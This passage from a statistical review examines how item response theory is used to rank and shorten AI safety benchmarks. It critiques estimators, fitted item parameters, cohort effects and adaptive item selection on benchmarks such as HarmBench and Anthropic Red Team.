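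In Warm's simulations, his method did better than maximum likelihood and the posterior mode on several criteria, though the simulations treated the item parameters as known. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* notes that the posterior mean has a smaller average squared error than maximum likelihood but more bias. Near the ceiling, this bias makes the safest models look less safe than they are, because the posterior mean pulls every estimate towards the average.

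The choice among the three methods hardly affects the ranking. If all the models answered the same items, the methods put them in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them. None of the methods can separate two models that both passed every item.

The choice of estimator matters when bounding a failure rate. In the example, the posterior mode for a perfect score implies a failure rate of 0.39%, while Warm's estimate implies 0.12%. The first figure depends on an assumption about how abilities vary across models, which is an odd basis for a claim about one model. The 95% upper limit from the raw count, about 0.75%, uses only the model's own answers.

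### The claim that IRT separates models at the ceiling

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six safety benchmarks. They took results for four from the HELM Safety leaderboard and ran the other two themselves. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice safety questions. The biology part of WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a model passes an item if it doesn't answer correctly.

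| Benchmark | Models | Items | Models scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 19 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | Several |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0 |

On the leaderboard's benchmarks, they counted a response as a pass only if the judge gave it the highest safety rating. This strict rule may help explain why no model exceeds 0.95 on AIR-Bench, which Stanford AIMS Lab marks as saturated. They estimated abilities by the posterior mode, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.

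Spagliardi and colleagues' main example is Anthropic Red Team, where the 67 models with raw scores above 0.95 have abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. They conclude that models that look similarly safe by raw score, such as 0.957 and 0.999, can differ by nearly five "standard units" of ability, and that IRT ranks the safest models more finely.

But on 1,000 items, those two raw scores mean 43 failures and one failure. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.0065, so the scores differ by about 6.5 standard errors, which is enough to tell the models apart without IRT. The scores look alike only because both fall in the top twentieth of a scale from 0 to 1.

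#### Rescaling

Much of the wide spread in abilities comes from changing the scale. Converting a pass rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches the top of the scale in a similar way without using any information about individual items.

| Failures out of 1,000 | Pass rate | Log-odds | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 4.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 5.52 | 0.50 |
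| 1 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The log-odds of 0.957 and 0.999 differ by 3.8 units, compared with 4.9 units in the IRT fit. The two units aren't exactly the same size, since the fitted discriminations need not average 1, but the comparison shows that converting the scores to log-odds produces most of the gap without fitting an IRT model.

Log-odds widen the gaps between near-perfect scores, but they also widen the standard errors. A model with four failures and a model with one differ by 1.39 in log-odds, with a standard error of 1.12. On the raw scale they differ by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.0022. The evidence for a real difference is weak on both scales.

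The phrase "standard units" is misleading too. The unit is the standard deviation of the assumed prior, and the fitted abilities on Anthropic Red Team don't resemble that prior. The prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, puts 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 67 of the 77 models, or 87%, are at or above that level. Under the same prior, fewer than one model in a billion would have an ability of 6.06 or higher.

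A likely reason is that Spagliardi and colleagues also gave the item difficulties a normal prior centred on 0. With 1,000 items and only 77 models, the items largely determine where zero falls on the scale, so models that pass nearly every item must have estimated abilities far above it.

The top estimate also shows some strain between the prior and the data. With this prior, the posterior mode is the point where

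θ = Σ a(x − P)

with x equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The right-hand side is the number of failures that the curves predict minus the number that occurred, with each failure weighted by the item's discrimination. At an ability of 6.06, the curves therefore predict about six more weighted failures than the model had. If every discrimination were 1, a model with a single failure would have an expected seven. The prior is holding the estimate well below where the answers alone would put it, so the exact value of 6.06 owes a lot to the prior.

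#### Weighting by discrimination

IRT can also change the order of the models, which adds information to the raw score. If every item had the same discrimination, models that answered the same items would rank the same by ability as by raw score. In the 2PL, the order depends on Σax, the sum of the discriminations of the items each model passed.

Suppose two models each fail four items out of 1,000, the first only on items with a discrimination of 0.5 and the second only on items with a discrimination of 2. Their raw scores tie, but the first model loses 2 points of the weighted sum and the second loses 8, so IRT ranks the first model higher.

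Difficulty doesn't enter this sum, so when every model answers the same items, hard items affect the ability estimate differently from easy ones only if their discriminations also differ. Difficulty has an effect of its own when models answer different items. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that ability scores could delay saturation because hard and easy items affect the estimate differently, which requires one of these two conditions.

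Breaking ties could be useful, because 67 models score above 0.95 and a 1,000-item benchmark has only 50 possible raw scores in that range. Down-weighting items with low discrimination makes sense if their failures come from faulty labels or an erratic judge. But a failure can also look erratic when a generally cautious model has one odd and dangerous weakness, and IRT would then discount the failure that matters most. The weights are also only as reliable as the fitted discriminations, which near the ceiling may depend on one or two failing models.

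Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between ability and raw score on every benchmark. This shows that the fit is sensible, but also that IRT mostly reproduces the ranking people already had. Even so, with 77 models, a correlation of 0.97 corresponds to a typical shift of about five places, which could considerably change the order among 67 models bunched near the top.

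Showing that these shifts are improvements requires a standard other than the raw score. In their work on capability benchmarks, Hofmann and colleagues used the order of checkpoints in a model's training run, reasonably assuming that later checkpoints are better. They found that ability scores on adaptively chosen items followed this order more closely than several other methods of scoring a reduced benchmark did. Spagliardi and colleagues judge their short tests by how well the tests reproduce the raw-score ranking, so their results can't show that ability is a better guide than the raw score.

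Spagliardi and colleagues' check of the item curves has little power near the ceiling. They averaged each item's predicted chance of passing across models and compared it with the item's actual pass rate. On Anthropic Red Team the typical error was only 0.008, but for an item with a pass rate of 0.98, that is 40% of the failure rate. They also note that the check uses the same data as the fit.

#### Standard errors

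Whether IRT separates the top models depends on how uncertain their ability estimates are. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for the standard error but report no standard errors for the 67 models. The ability range of nearly five units could reflect either a clear ranking of all the models or a few well-separated groups whose members are indistinguishable.

A useful table would list each model's estimated ability, its number of failures, and a standard error that excludes the prior's contribution. The standard error should also account for uncertainty in the item curves, which the usual formula treats as exactly known.

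Splitting the items would be a more direct test. An analyst could divide the 1,000 items into random halves, rank the 67 top models on each half by ability and by raw score, and see which method's rankings agree better across the halves. If the ability rankings agree better, the weighting adds real information about the top models. The analyst should fit the item curves on a different set of models, because fitting them on the same 67 could let the same chance failures influence both halves.

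### Guessing and slip parameters

The 2PL assumes that the chance of passing falls to 0 for the weakest models and rises to 1 for the strongest. Richer models relax this:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The guessing parameter c is the lowest possible chance of passing, which allows for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds c, and the four-parameter model (4PL) also adds d, the highest possible chance of passing. Even the most able AI model therefore has a 1 − d chance of slipping.

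On safety benchmarks, the lower asymptote c and the upper asymptote d can both be read as judge error. If a judge catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses, c is 0.10 and d is 0.98. A model that behaves perfectly would get about eight flags on 400 items, so a few recorded failures should hardly count against a model.

Slips remove much of the remaining information in near-ceiling items, because a failure may well be a false flag. With d at 0.98, no guessing and a discrimination of 1, the information from an item four units below the model's level drops from 0.018 to 0.008. The information from an item at the model's level barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.24. The 400 easy items would then provide only as much information as about 14 items at the model's level, instead of 28.

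*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared the 2PL, 3PL and 4PL on eight safety benchmarks, each with about 170 AI models, and found that the richer models rarely helped. It used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards close fit and penalizes each extra parameter by two points. The 3PL did better than the 2PL only on HarmBench, by 60 points. On the other seven benchmarks it did worse, by between 183 and 2,880 points, and the 4PL did worse on all eight. The paper suggests that a lenient judge might explain the HarmBench result, since it would give even bad responses some chance of passing.

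On seven of the eight benchmarks, an even simpler model than the 2PL, with the same discrimination for every item, scored better on a stricter measure, the Bayesian information criterion. The researchers kept the 2PL because likelihood-ratio tests clearly rejected equal discriminations on every benchmark. That is reasonable, but the conflict between the two results suggests that a cohort of 170 is already small for estimating two parameters per item.

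These results don't show that guessing and slips are absent. On AdvBench, the 3PL has 520 more parameters than the 2PL, which add a penalty of 1,040 points to its AIC, but its AIC was 1,132 points worse. The 3PL must therefore have fitted the data less well than the 2PL. That should be impossible at the best fit, because the 3PL becomes the 2PL when every c is 0. The cause could be the priors that the researchers placed on the extra parameters, or a search that missed the best fit. They also report that the 4PL sometimes fitted less well than the 3PL.

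Near-ceiling items make c and d especially hard to estimate. The estimate of c depends on models whose ability is far below the item's difficulty, and few models are that weak. The parameter d is hard to estimate because the same data have several explanations. If one model in 170 fails an item, the item may be very easy with a gentle slope, or every model may have a 0.6% chance of slipping. Magis and Raîche warn that both c and d take many test-takers to estimate.

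Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) preferred the 4PL for 11 capability benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and fitted it with a neural network. But they had only 12 models, so they estimated each item's four parameters from at most 12 pass-or-fail results. A rival network built on a one-parameter model predicted held-out answers about equally well (an AUC of 0.852 against 0.849), so it is doubtful that the extra parameters explain the good predictions.

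A safety analyst can also measure d separately. Magis and Raîche describe earlier work on adaptive testing that set d to 0.98 or 0.99 for every item, so that an early careless mistake wouldn't drag down a strong test-taker's score. They object to estimating item parameters this way because the value was arbitrary. The value is no longer arbitrary if people have checked a sample of good responses to find how often the judge wrongly flags them, although it may still vary between items and models.

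### Models for traits that most people lack

Psychiatric questionnaires have a similar problem to safety benchmarks. Most people in the general population report no symptoms of a given disorder, so their scores cluster at one end of the scale. Psychometricians have developed IRT models for such data, and a failure on a safety benchmark would correspond to a symptom in these models.

#### Unipolar models

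An ordinary ability scale runs without limit in both directions, which is odd for a trait such as problem gambling. Some people have more of it than others, but those who never gamble don't have ever greater amounts of its opposite. Lucke's unipolar models use a scale that starts at zero, where zero means that the trait is absent. One version, the log-logistic model, could give a model's chance of failing a safety item as

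P(fail) = λsᵃ / (1 + λsᵃ)

where s is the severity of the model's tendency to fail, λ reflects how easily the item provokes a failure, and a is again the discrimination. A severity of zero means that the model never fails. For a perfect row, the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly zero, which is finite but just as overconfident as an infinite ability.

Setting s = e^(−θ) turns this formula into the 2PL. If the assumed distribution of s matches that of θ, the two models therefore predict the same chance of every pass and failure, so they fit any dataset equally well.

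The models at the ceiling look very different on the two scales, though. The abilities of 1.19 and 6.06 on Anthropic Red Team become severities of 0.30 and 0.002, while a weaker model with an ability of −1 has a severity of 2.7. On the severity scale, the 67 top models are close together near zero, and the large differences are among the unsafe models. The wide gaps that Spagliardi and colleagues found at the top thus partly result from the scale they chose.

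The severity scale is arguably better suited to safety. When failures are rare and the discrimination is 1, the chance of failing is almost proportional to the severity s, so halving s roughly halves the expected number of failures, which a reader can understand without knowing IRT.

#### Zero-inflated models

Data are zero-inflated when they contain more zeros than a standard distribution would produce. Li, Kwok and Lawrence (2026) give substance use and violent behaviour as typical examples in *Estimating marginal effects with zero-inflated models*. *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs*, a paper on measuring depression, describes IRT models for populations in which the trait applies to only some people. Wall, Park and Moustaki published a zero-inflated IRT model for psychiatric disorders in 2015. A more recent version has two correlated traits, one representing susceptibility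 to the condition.

In its simplest form, such a model assumes that a share π of the cohort can never fail and that the rest follow an ordinary 2PL. If a model from the second group has a probability m of passing everything, then

share of perfect rows = π + (1 − π)m

On the 400-item benchmark from the earlier example, m is about 0.04 if abilities in the second group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If 30 of 80 models have perfect rows, π is about 0.35. A model with a perfect row would then have a 93% chance of belonging to the group that never fails.

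That is a strong conclusion to draw from 400 passes, and it rests almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution. If abilities have a long upper tail, the same 30 perfect rows could come from models that all fail occasionally, at rates too low to show up in 400 items. A psychiatrist may have independent reasons to think that a disorder doesn't apply to some people. For language models, the corresponding claim would be that no prompt of this kind can ever make the model comply, which is what a safety evaluator wants to find out. *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs* mentions methods that estimate the shape of the trait's distribution from the data, but perfect rows contain little information about the shape of the upper tail.

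Neither Spagliardi and colleagues nor *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a zero-inflated or unipolar model. Both assume that abilities are normally distributed, with no separate group of AI models that never fail. In some safety data, a zero-inflated model would have few uniform results to explain. Only one of the 81 AI models in Stanford AIMS Lab's HarmBench data had the same result on every item.

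The role-play jailbreak that Wang and colleagues tested looks like a better candidate, because half of the models refused every request. A zero-inflated model might well have put most of these in the group that never fails, but each of them failed at least once under one of the other two jailbreaks.

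## How far fitted item parameters can be trusted

Ability estimates depend on the item curves, and the usual formulas treat those curves as known. But software has to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from one column of the response matrix, and if 79 of 80 models pass an item, that column contains only one failure.

### Fitting a curve to one failure

If the models' abilities were known, fitting an item's 2PL curve would be an ordinary logistic regression. With one failing model of ability θ_f, the best-fitting curve satisfies two equations, summed over all the models:

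Σ(1 − P) = 1 and Σ(1 − P)θ = θ_f

When only one of 80 models fails an item, the fit makes the expected number of failures equal the observed number, and the fitted discrimination depends entirely on which model failed. If abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the discrimination is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the failing model's ability is below the average.

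| Ability of the failing model | Fitted discrimination | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −9.0 |
| −1.0 | 1.0 | −4.8 |
| −1.7 | 2.0 | −3.1 |
| Lowest in the cohort | Infinite | Just above the failing model |

The item's pass rate is the same in every row, but its fitted difficulty varies by about six units. If the failing model is better than average, the fitted discrimination is negative.

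In the last row, the item splits the cohort perfectly, because every model that fails is weaker than every model that passes. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the discrimination estimate has no finite best value. If no model fails an item, lowering its difficulty always improves the fit, so the difficulty estimate goes to minus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes both problems and excludes items with uniform results before fitting. Even so, when the 2PL was fitted without further safeguards, the software reached its iteration limit on most of the eight benchmarks.

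A single failure may also disappear on a second run, and if it was the only failure on an item, the data then contain no information about that item's curve. The researchers collected one answer per model and item at temperature zero, which makes answers more repeatable. When they queried some models again, the median model received a different verdict on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of the TruthfulQA items.

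### How many models a fit needs

*Estimability before accuracy*, a study of classroom-sized tests, shows how the 2PL behaves in small samples. It used simulated students, so the true parameters were known, and no true discrimination exceeded about 2.

| Students | Largest fitted discrimination | Typical error in discrimination | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.77 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
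| 80 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 3.05 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

These averages make the smallest samples look better than they are, because they leave out runs without an acceptable solution, which were common with 40 students. Estimates for near-ceiling items should be worse than those for the typical item in such a table, because their precision depends on the number of failures. Among 80 models, the standard error of an item's log-odds is 0.22 with 40 failures and 1.0 with one.

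*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) reports more encouraging results, but its simulations differ from a typical safety benchmark. With about ten systems, the 2PL recovered the true ranking almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.993 in every condition. However, Kang generated the data from a 2PL, used only six to eight items, and gave each system 200 to 1,000 attempts at each item. A safety benchmark usually has hundreds of items and one attempt at each. The 2PL also helped only when data were incomplete, since a simple average recovered the ranking just as well when every system took every item.

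### Why the highest estimates are the least trustworthy

Errors in discrimination estimates matter most when someone uses the estimates to choose items. Some of the items with the highest estimates really do discriminate well, but others rank high because of chance patterns in the data, which don't carry over to new models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect by splitting the models at random into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. Averaged over ten splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

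Retention that low could occur even if all items had the same true discrimination. Suppose 520 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the errors in the fitted values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The 25 items with the highest estimates in one half would average 2.9 in that half and 1.1 in the other, so they would keep 39% of their first average.

Such errors also make a set of items look varied. A common measure of variation is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Spagliardi and colleagues report coefficients for discrimination from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 on the biology part of WMDP. Error alone would give the 520 identical items a coefficient of about 0.53, so a wide spread of fitted values is weak evidence that items really differ.

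#### Shrinkage

The standard remedy is to penalise extreme estimates (regularisation), usually through a prior on the item parameters. The researchers used a log-normal prior on discrimination, which keeps it positive and makes very large values unlikely. They put a normal prior on the intercept, −ab, which determines the chance of passing at an ability of zero. This prior discourages extreme difficulties.

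A prior pulls each estimate towards a central value, an effect known as shrinkage. If the prior for log discrimination has standard deviation τ and the estimate has standard error s, the estimate keeps approximately this share of its distance from the prior's centre:

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose two items both have a fitted discrimination of 6, and the prior is centred on 1 with τ = 0.5. The first item has many failures and a standard error of 0.2, so its discrimination shrinks only to 4.7. The second has a single failure and a standard error of 1, so its discrimination shrinks to 1.4. The prior therefore has the most influence on near-ceiling items, because their few failures provide little information about discrimination.

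With the priors, retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, but shrinkage raises retention automatically, even when items are identical. For the 520 identical items, a prior with τ = 0.5 would raise retention from 39% to 61%, and one with τ = 0.25 would raise it to 82%. A prior that forced every discrimination to be equal would give 100%.

The researchers report that the priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly moderated the extreme values. That makes the regularised fit preferable to the unregularised one, but it doesn't show that the 25 chosen items discriminate best. Showing that would require the ranking of items by discrimination to agree between the halves.

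Shrinkage can also distort item parameters. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) studies a version of the 2PL that estimates the centre and width of its priors from the data. This helps in small samples, but a poor set-up can introduce bias through unintended shrinkage. On a safety benchmark, this could affect an item that only a few dangerous models fail. Even if the item separates those models perfectly from the rest, the prior will pull its estimated parameters towards typical values, because one or two failures are too little data to outweigh the prior. Anyone who publishes item parameters should therefore publish the width of the priors too.

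### Skewed and clustered cohorts

Small samples are only part of the difficulty. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated response matrices with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They covered 18,000 conditions and three IRT models, and compared four estimation methods:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities to find the item parameters that best explain the data.
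- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters and summarises them.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a faster approximation.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains separate networks for models and items.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled well could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed, so a large fit that runs quickly may still be untrustworthy. Zhou and colleagues fit 41,871 items with the neural method, using answers from only 12 models, which is the kind of data that Jiang and colleagues warn about. The simulated answers came from IRT models, and real answers may also break those models' assumptions, so real fits could be worse.

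The estimated difficulty of a near-ceiling item depends on how abilities are distributed in the cohort. Suppose 76 of 80 models have abilities above −1, and the other four, which developers trained to refuse nothing, lie near −5. If only those four fail an item, its difficulty could be anywhere between −5 and −1, because no tested model has an ability in that range. A method that assumes a normal distribution may still report a precise figure, which for a very sharp item would be about −1.6, the point with 5% of a standard normal distribution below it.

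Human data raise the same concern. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 sets of test and questionnaire responses twice, once assuming a normal distribution and once estimating its shape. Some of the estimated shapes were skewed, heavy-tailed or flat in places, and a few had several peaks. Item estimates and people's scores didn't change in parallel between the two fits, so item parameters can shift even when the ranking of models is stable. Other flexible methods mostly flagged the same data sets as unusual, but their estimates of how unusual differed somewhat. Refitting with a flexible distribution is therefore better for flagging doubtful item parameters than for correcting them.

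### What changes with the cohort

In theory, IRT item parameters have an advantage over pass rates because adding weak models to a cohort lowers an item's pass rate but doesn't change its curve. The curve stays the same only if the 2PL is correct for both cohorts, and even then the parameter values depend on the scale. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −2 in a broad cohort. A second cohort contains only strong models, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first cohort's scale. If the analyst sets the second cohort's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, the same curve has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of −7. Parameters from different cohorts are comparable only after an analyst has put them on one scale, for example by using items that both cohorts answered.

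The choice of cohort also determines which items have finite item parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a cohort of models with between one billion and about a trillion parameters. In that cohort, all 520 items in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, had at least one pass and one failure. Far fewer items would have both in a cohort of frontier models. If each of 20 such models independently failed 0.5% of the items, about 470 of the 520 would have no failures and therefore no finite difficulty.

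One unusual model could explain why all 520 items survived. The cohort includes Llama Guard 4, a classifier that normally replies with a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of a refusal. AdvBench's string rule looks for refusal phrases, so Llama Guard could fail every item without helping with any of them. Its fitted ability would then be the lowest in the cohort, and any item that only it failed would separate it perfectly from the other models. Removing Llama Guard and counting the items that still have a failure would show whether it is the cause.

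Even a carefully chosen cohort goes out of date. If developers train new models on requests like those in AdvBench, these items become easier relative to the rest, and rescaling cannot correct this shift. The researchers accept that new settings and future models will need their own calibration.

### Models from the same family

The 192 models come from 36 developers, and seven developers account for 122 of them. Alibaba has 36 versions of Qwen, Mistral has 19 models and OpenAI has 17. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so they tend to fail the same items.

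The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give equally precise results. If the results of any two models from the same developer on an item correlate at r, and models from different developers are unrelated, the effective sample size for the item's pass rate is

N² / (N + r(Σn² − N))

where N is the total number of models and n is the number from each developer. Here N is 192 and Σn² is 2,826. The effective sample size is about 81 if r is 0.1, 51 if r is 0.2 and only 24 if r is 0.5. Difficulty and discrimination lose information in a similar way, though the exact loss depends on how much of the similarity the models' abilities already explain.

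Some entries in the catalogue may be the same model. Two entries differed from each other on at most 9.4% of items, while each one's own results changed on at least 10.0% of items when the researchers reran it. If such a model fails an item that every other model passes, the matrix records two failures, and the second looks like independent confirmation of the first.

Shared failures can also change what the ability scale measures. If all the Qwen models fail a group of items for a reason peculiar to Qwen, those items will correlate strongly. The fit may then give them high discriminations, in which case estimated ability partly reflects whether a model is a Qwen model.

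Testing the same models again doesn't solve this, because it adds no independent models. The method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* can use the number of times a model passes an item over several attempts, but more precise item parameters still require more models, preferably from developers not yet in the cohort.

### Checks on a fitted set of items

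Split-half retention is easy to compute, but a random split puts some Qwen models in each half, so the halves can agree because of quirks those models share. Assigning each model family to a single half gives a stricter test. The analyst should also simulate responses from a fit with equal discriminations and compute retention the same way, with the same priors. If retention is no higher for the real responses than for the simulated ones, it provides no evidence that some items discriminate better than others. The rank correlation between the two halves' discriminations is also worth reporting.

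Testing the fitted curves on held-out models shows whether they can predict new results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted the item parameters on 75% of the models, tested them on the other 25%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Holding out whole families would again be stricter. Accuracy is a poor measure near the ceiling, because on an item with a 99% pass rate, always predicting a pass is 99% accurate. Log loss is better because it heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. If the 2PL predicts held-out results no better than a model with equal discriminations, its discriminations shouldn't guide the choice of items.

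Refitting with one model family left out at a time shows which items' parameters depend on a particular family. Developer names don't always identify the family. The cohort includes models by Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that are built on Meta's Llama, so leaving out Llama means leaving these out too. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies a milder version of this check to difficulty estimates from 12 models, dropping one model at a time. If only one of the 12 fails an item, dropping that model leaves the item without a finite difficulty.

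Published item parameters should also come with intervals. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* uses bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in item parameters, and the same approach works here if the analyst resamples whole rows of the matrix, or better, whole families. With 80 models, an item that only one model fails will have no failures in about 37% of the resamples, which makes its estimated difficulty infinite. The analyst should report that percentage instead of dropping those resamples, because dropping them would make the interval too narrow.

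With a Bayesian fit, the analyst can compare each parameter's interval with its prior. If the interval for an item's discrimination is almost as wide as the prior, the models' answers provide almost no information about it, and it is safer to give the item the same discrimination as the others.

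## Choosing a smaller set of items

If nearly every model passes most items in a benchmark, an evaluator who only wants a ranking could run only the few items that separate models. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses. They spent only about $100 to test 29 models on SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP, so full runs aren't always expensive. Shorter tests save more when people grade the responses, or when a developer wants to test a model repeatedly during training.

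### Rules for a fixed subset

With a fixed subset, every new model answers the same items. An analyst chooses these items using results from models that have already taken the full benchmark, called training models here. Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the items.

#### Filtering by variance

They first drop any item whose variance across models, p(1 − p), is 0.01 or less. (The superscript 2 after this number in their paper is a footnote mark, not an exponent.) In the study's largest cohort, of 82 models, an item with one failure has a variance of 0.012, so the filter removes only items that every model passes or every model fails. In a cohort of 99 or more, it would also remove items with a single failure. A minimum number of failures would be a clearer rule because it means the same thing in every cohort.

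#### Total information

The analyst adds up each remaining item's Fisher information at the estimated abilities of all the training models, and keeps the k items with the highest totals. This favours items that are informative at the most common ability levels, even after the models at those levels have been measured well.

#### Greedy reduction of standard error

A greedy method builds the subset one item at a time. At each step, the analyst adds the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors,

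Σ 1/√(information about the model so far)

Suppose one chosen item gives 1 unit of information about each of three middling models but only 0.01 about a very safe one. A second item of the same kind would add 3.01 units in total. A different item would add 0.05 for each middling model and 0.5 for the safe one, or 0.65 in total. The similar item would add more information, but it would lower the sum of the four models' standard errors only from 13.0 to 9.2, while the different item would lower it to 4.3. The greedy method therefore chooses the different item.

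#### Difficulty quartiles

A variant sorts the items into four equal groups by fitted difficulty and takes the best item from each group in turn, so the subset always includes some easy items. On a benchmark near its ceiling, part of the subset then consists of items that hardly any model fails and whose fitted difficulties are unreliable.

#### Anchor points

The anchor-point method selects items to represent others. The analyst defines the distance between two items as 1 minus their Pearson correlation, groups the items into k clusters, and keeps the most central item of each cluster as its anchor. A model's score is the average of its scores on the anchors, weighted by the number of items in each cluster.

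When items nearly always pass, this method has the same weaknesses as phi. If the same model is the only one to fail each of 30 items, the distance between any two of those items is 0, so one anchor may represent all 30. A new model's answer to that anchor then counts 30 times.

#### Response disagreement

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISCO* that an analyst should simply choose the items on which models disagree most. Their method uses the probabilities each model assigns to a set of possible answers, then trains a separate predictor to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark from its outputs on the chosen items.

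Closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, so Spagliardi and colleagues used a simpler version. They rank items by the entropy of the pass rate,

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest when half the models pass. This gives exactly the same order as ranking by variance. It takes no account of which models fail, so an item with an erratic judge can rank as highly as one that separates safe models from unsafe ones.

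The full method also needs many training models. On MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, its rank correlation with the full test was 0.987 using 100 questions and 382 training models, but 0.844 with 30 training models. Scoring models on 100 random questions needs no training models and gave 0.916, so it was better than the full method with 30.

### Two steps of an adaptive test

In adaptive testing, different models get different items. The tester starts with an assumed ability of 0, gives the model the item with the most Fisher information at that ability, and updates the estimate after each answer. The table shows the information from four invented items at three ability levels.

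| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | At ability 0 | At 0.75 | At −0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Role-play | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Chemistry homework | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | Already used | Already used |
| Encoded request | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The homework item has the most information at an ability of 0, so it comes first. Suppose the model passes. With a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new estimate is the value that satisfies

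θ = 2(1 − P_homework)

which is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.72. At that ability the encoded request has the most information, so it comes next. If the model had failed the homework item, its estimate would have been −0.32 and the role-play would have come next.

Suppose the model fails the encoded request. The estimate now satisfies

θ = 2(1 − P_homework) − 2P_encoded

and falls to 0.61, with a standard error of 0.63. The plain request is the least informative item at every step, so a two-item test never includes it.

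Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive tests also include fewer mislabelled questions. A test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so adaptive tests are less likely to select them.

### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at a time, chose items using the others, and compared the held-out models' ranking on the short test with their ranking by raw score on all items. The figures below are correlations between the two rankings, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. The number of items shown is the number at which the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90, except on SafetyBench, where it never did.

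| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Total information | Greedy | Greedy with quartiles | Anchor points | Disagreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
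| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test uses six items, which supports the claim of a 99.9% reduction. Using 38 random items already gives a 99.3% reduction and reaches 0.93. The adaptive test therefore saves about 32 more responses per model, but it requires item parameters fitted to full results from dozens of other models. The adaptive test is worthwhile if those results already exist, as they did here, but not if someone has to collect them first.

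On Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, where many models score above 0.95, ranking items by how much models disagree on them works as well as adaptive testing. Most of the gain on these two benchmarks probably comes from skipping items that almost every model passes, which requires only the items' pass rates and no fitted item response theory (IRT) model.

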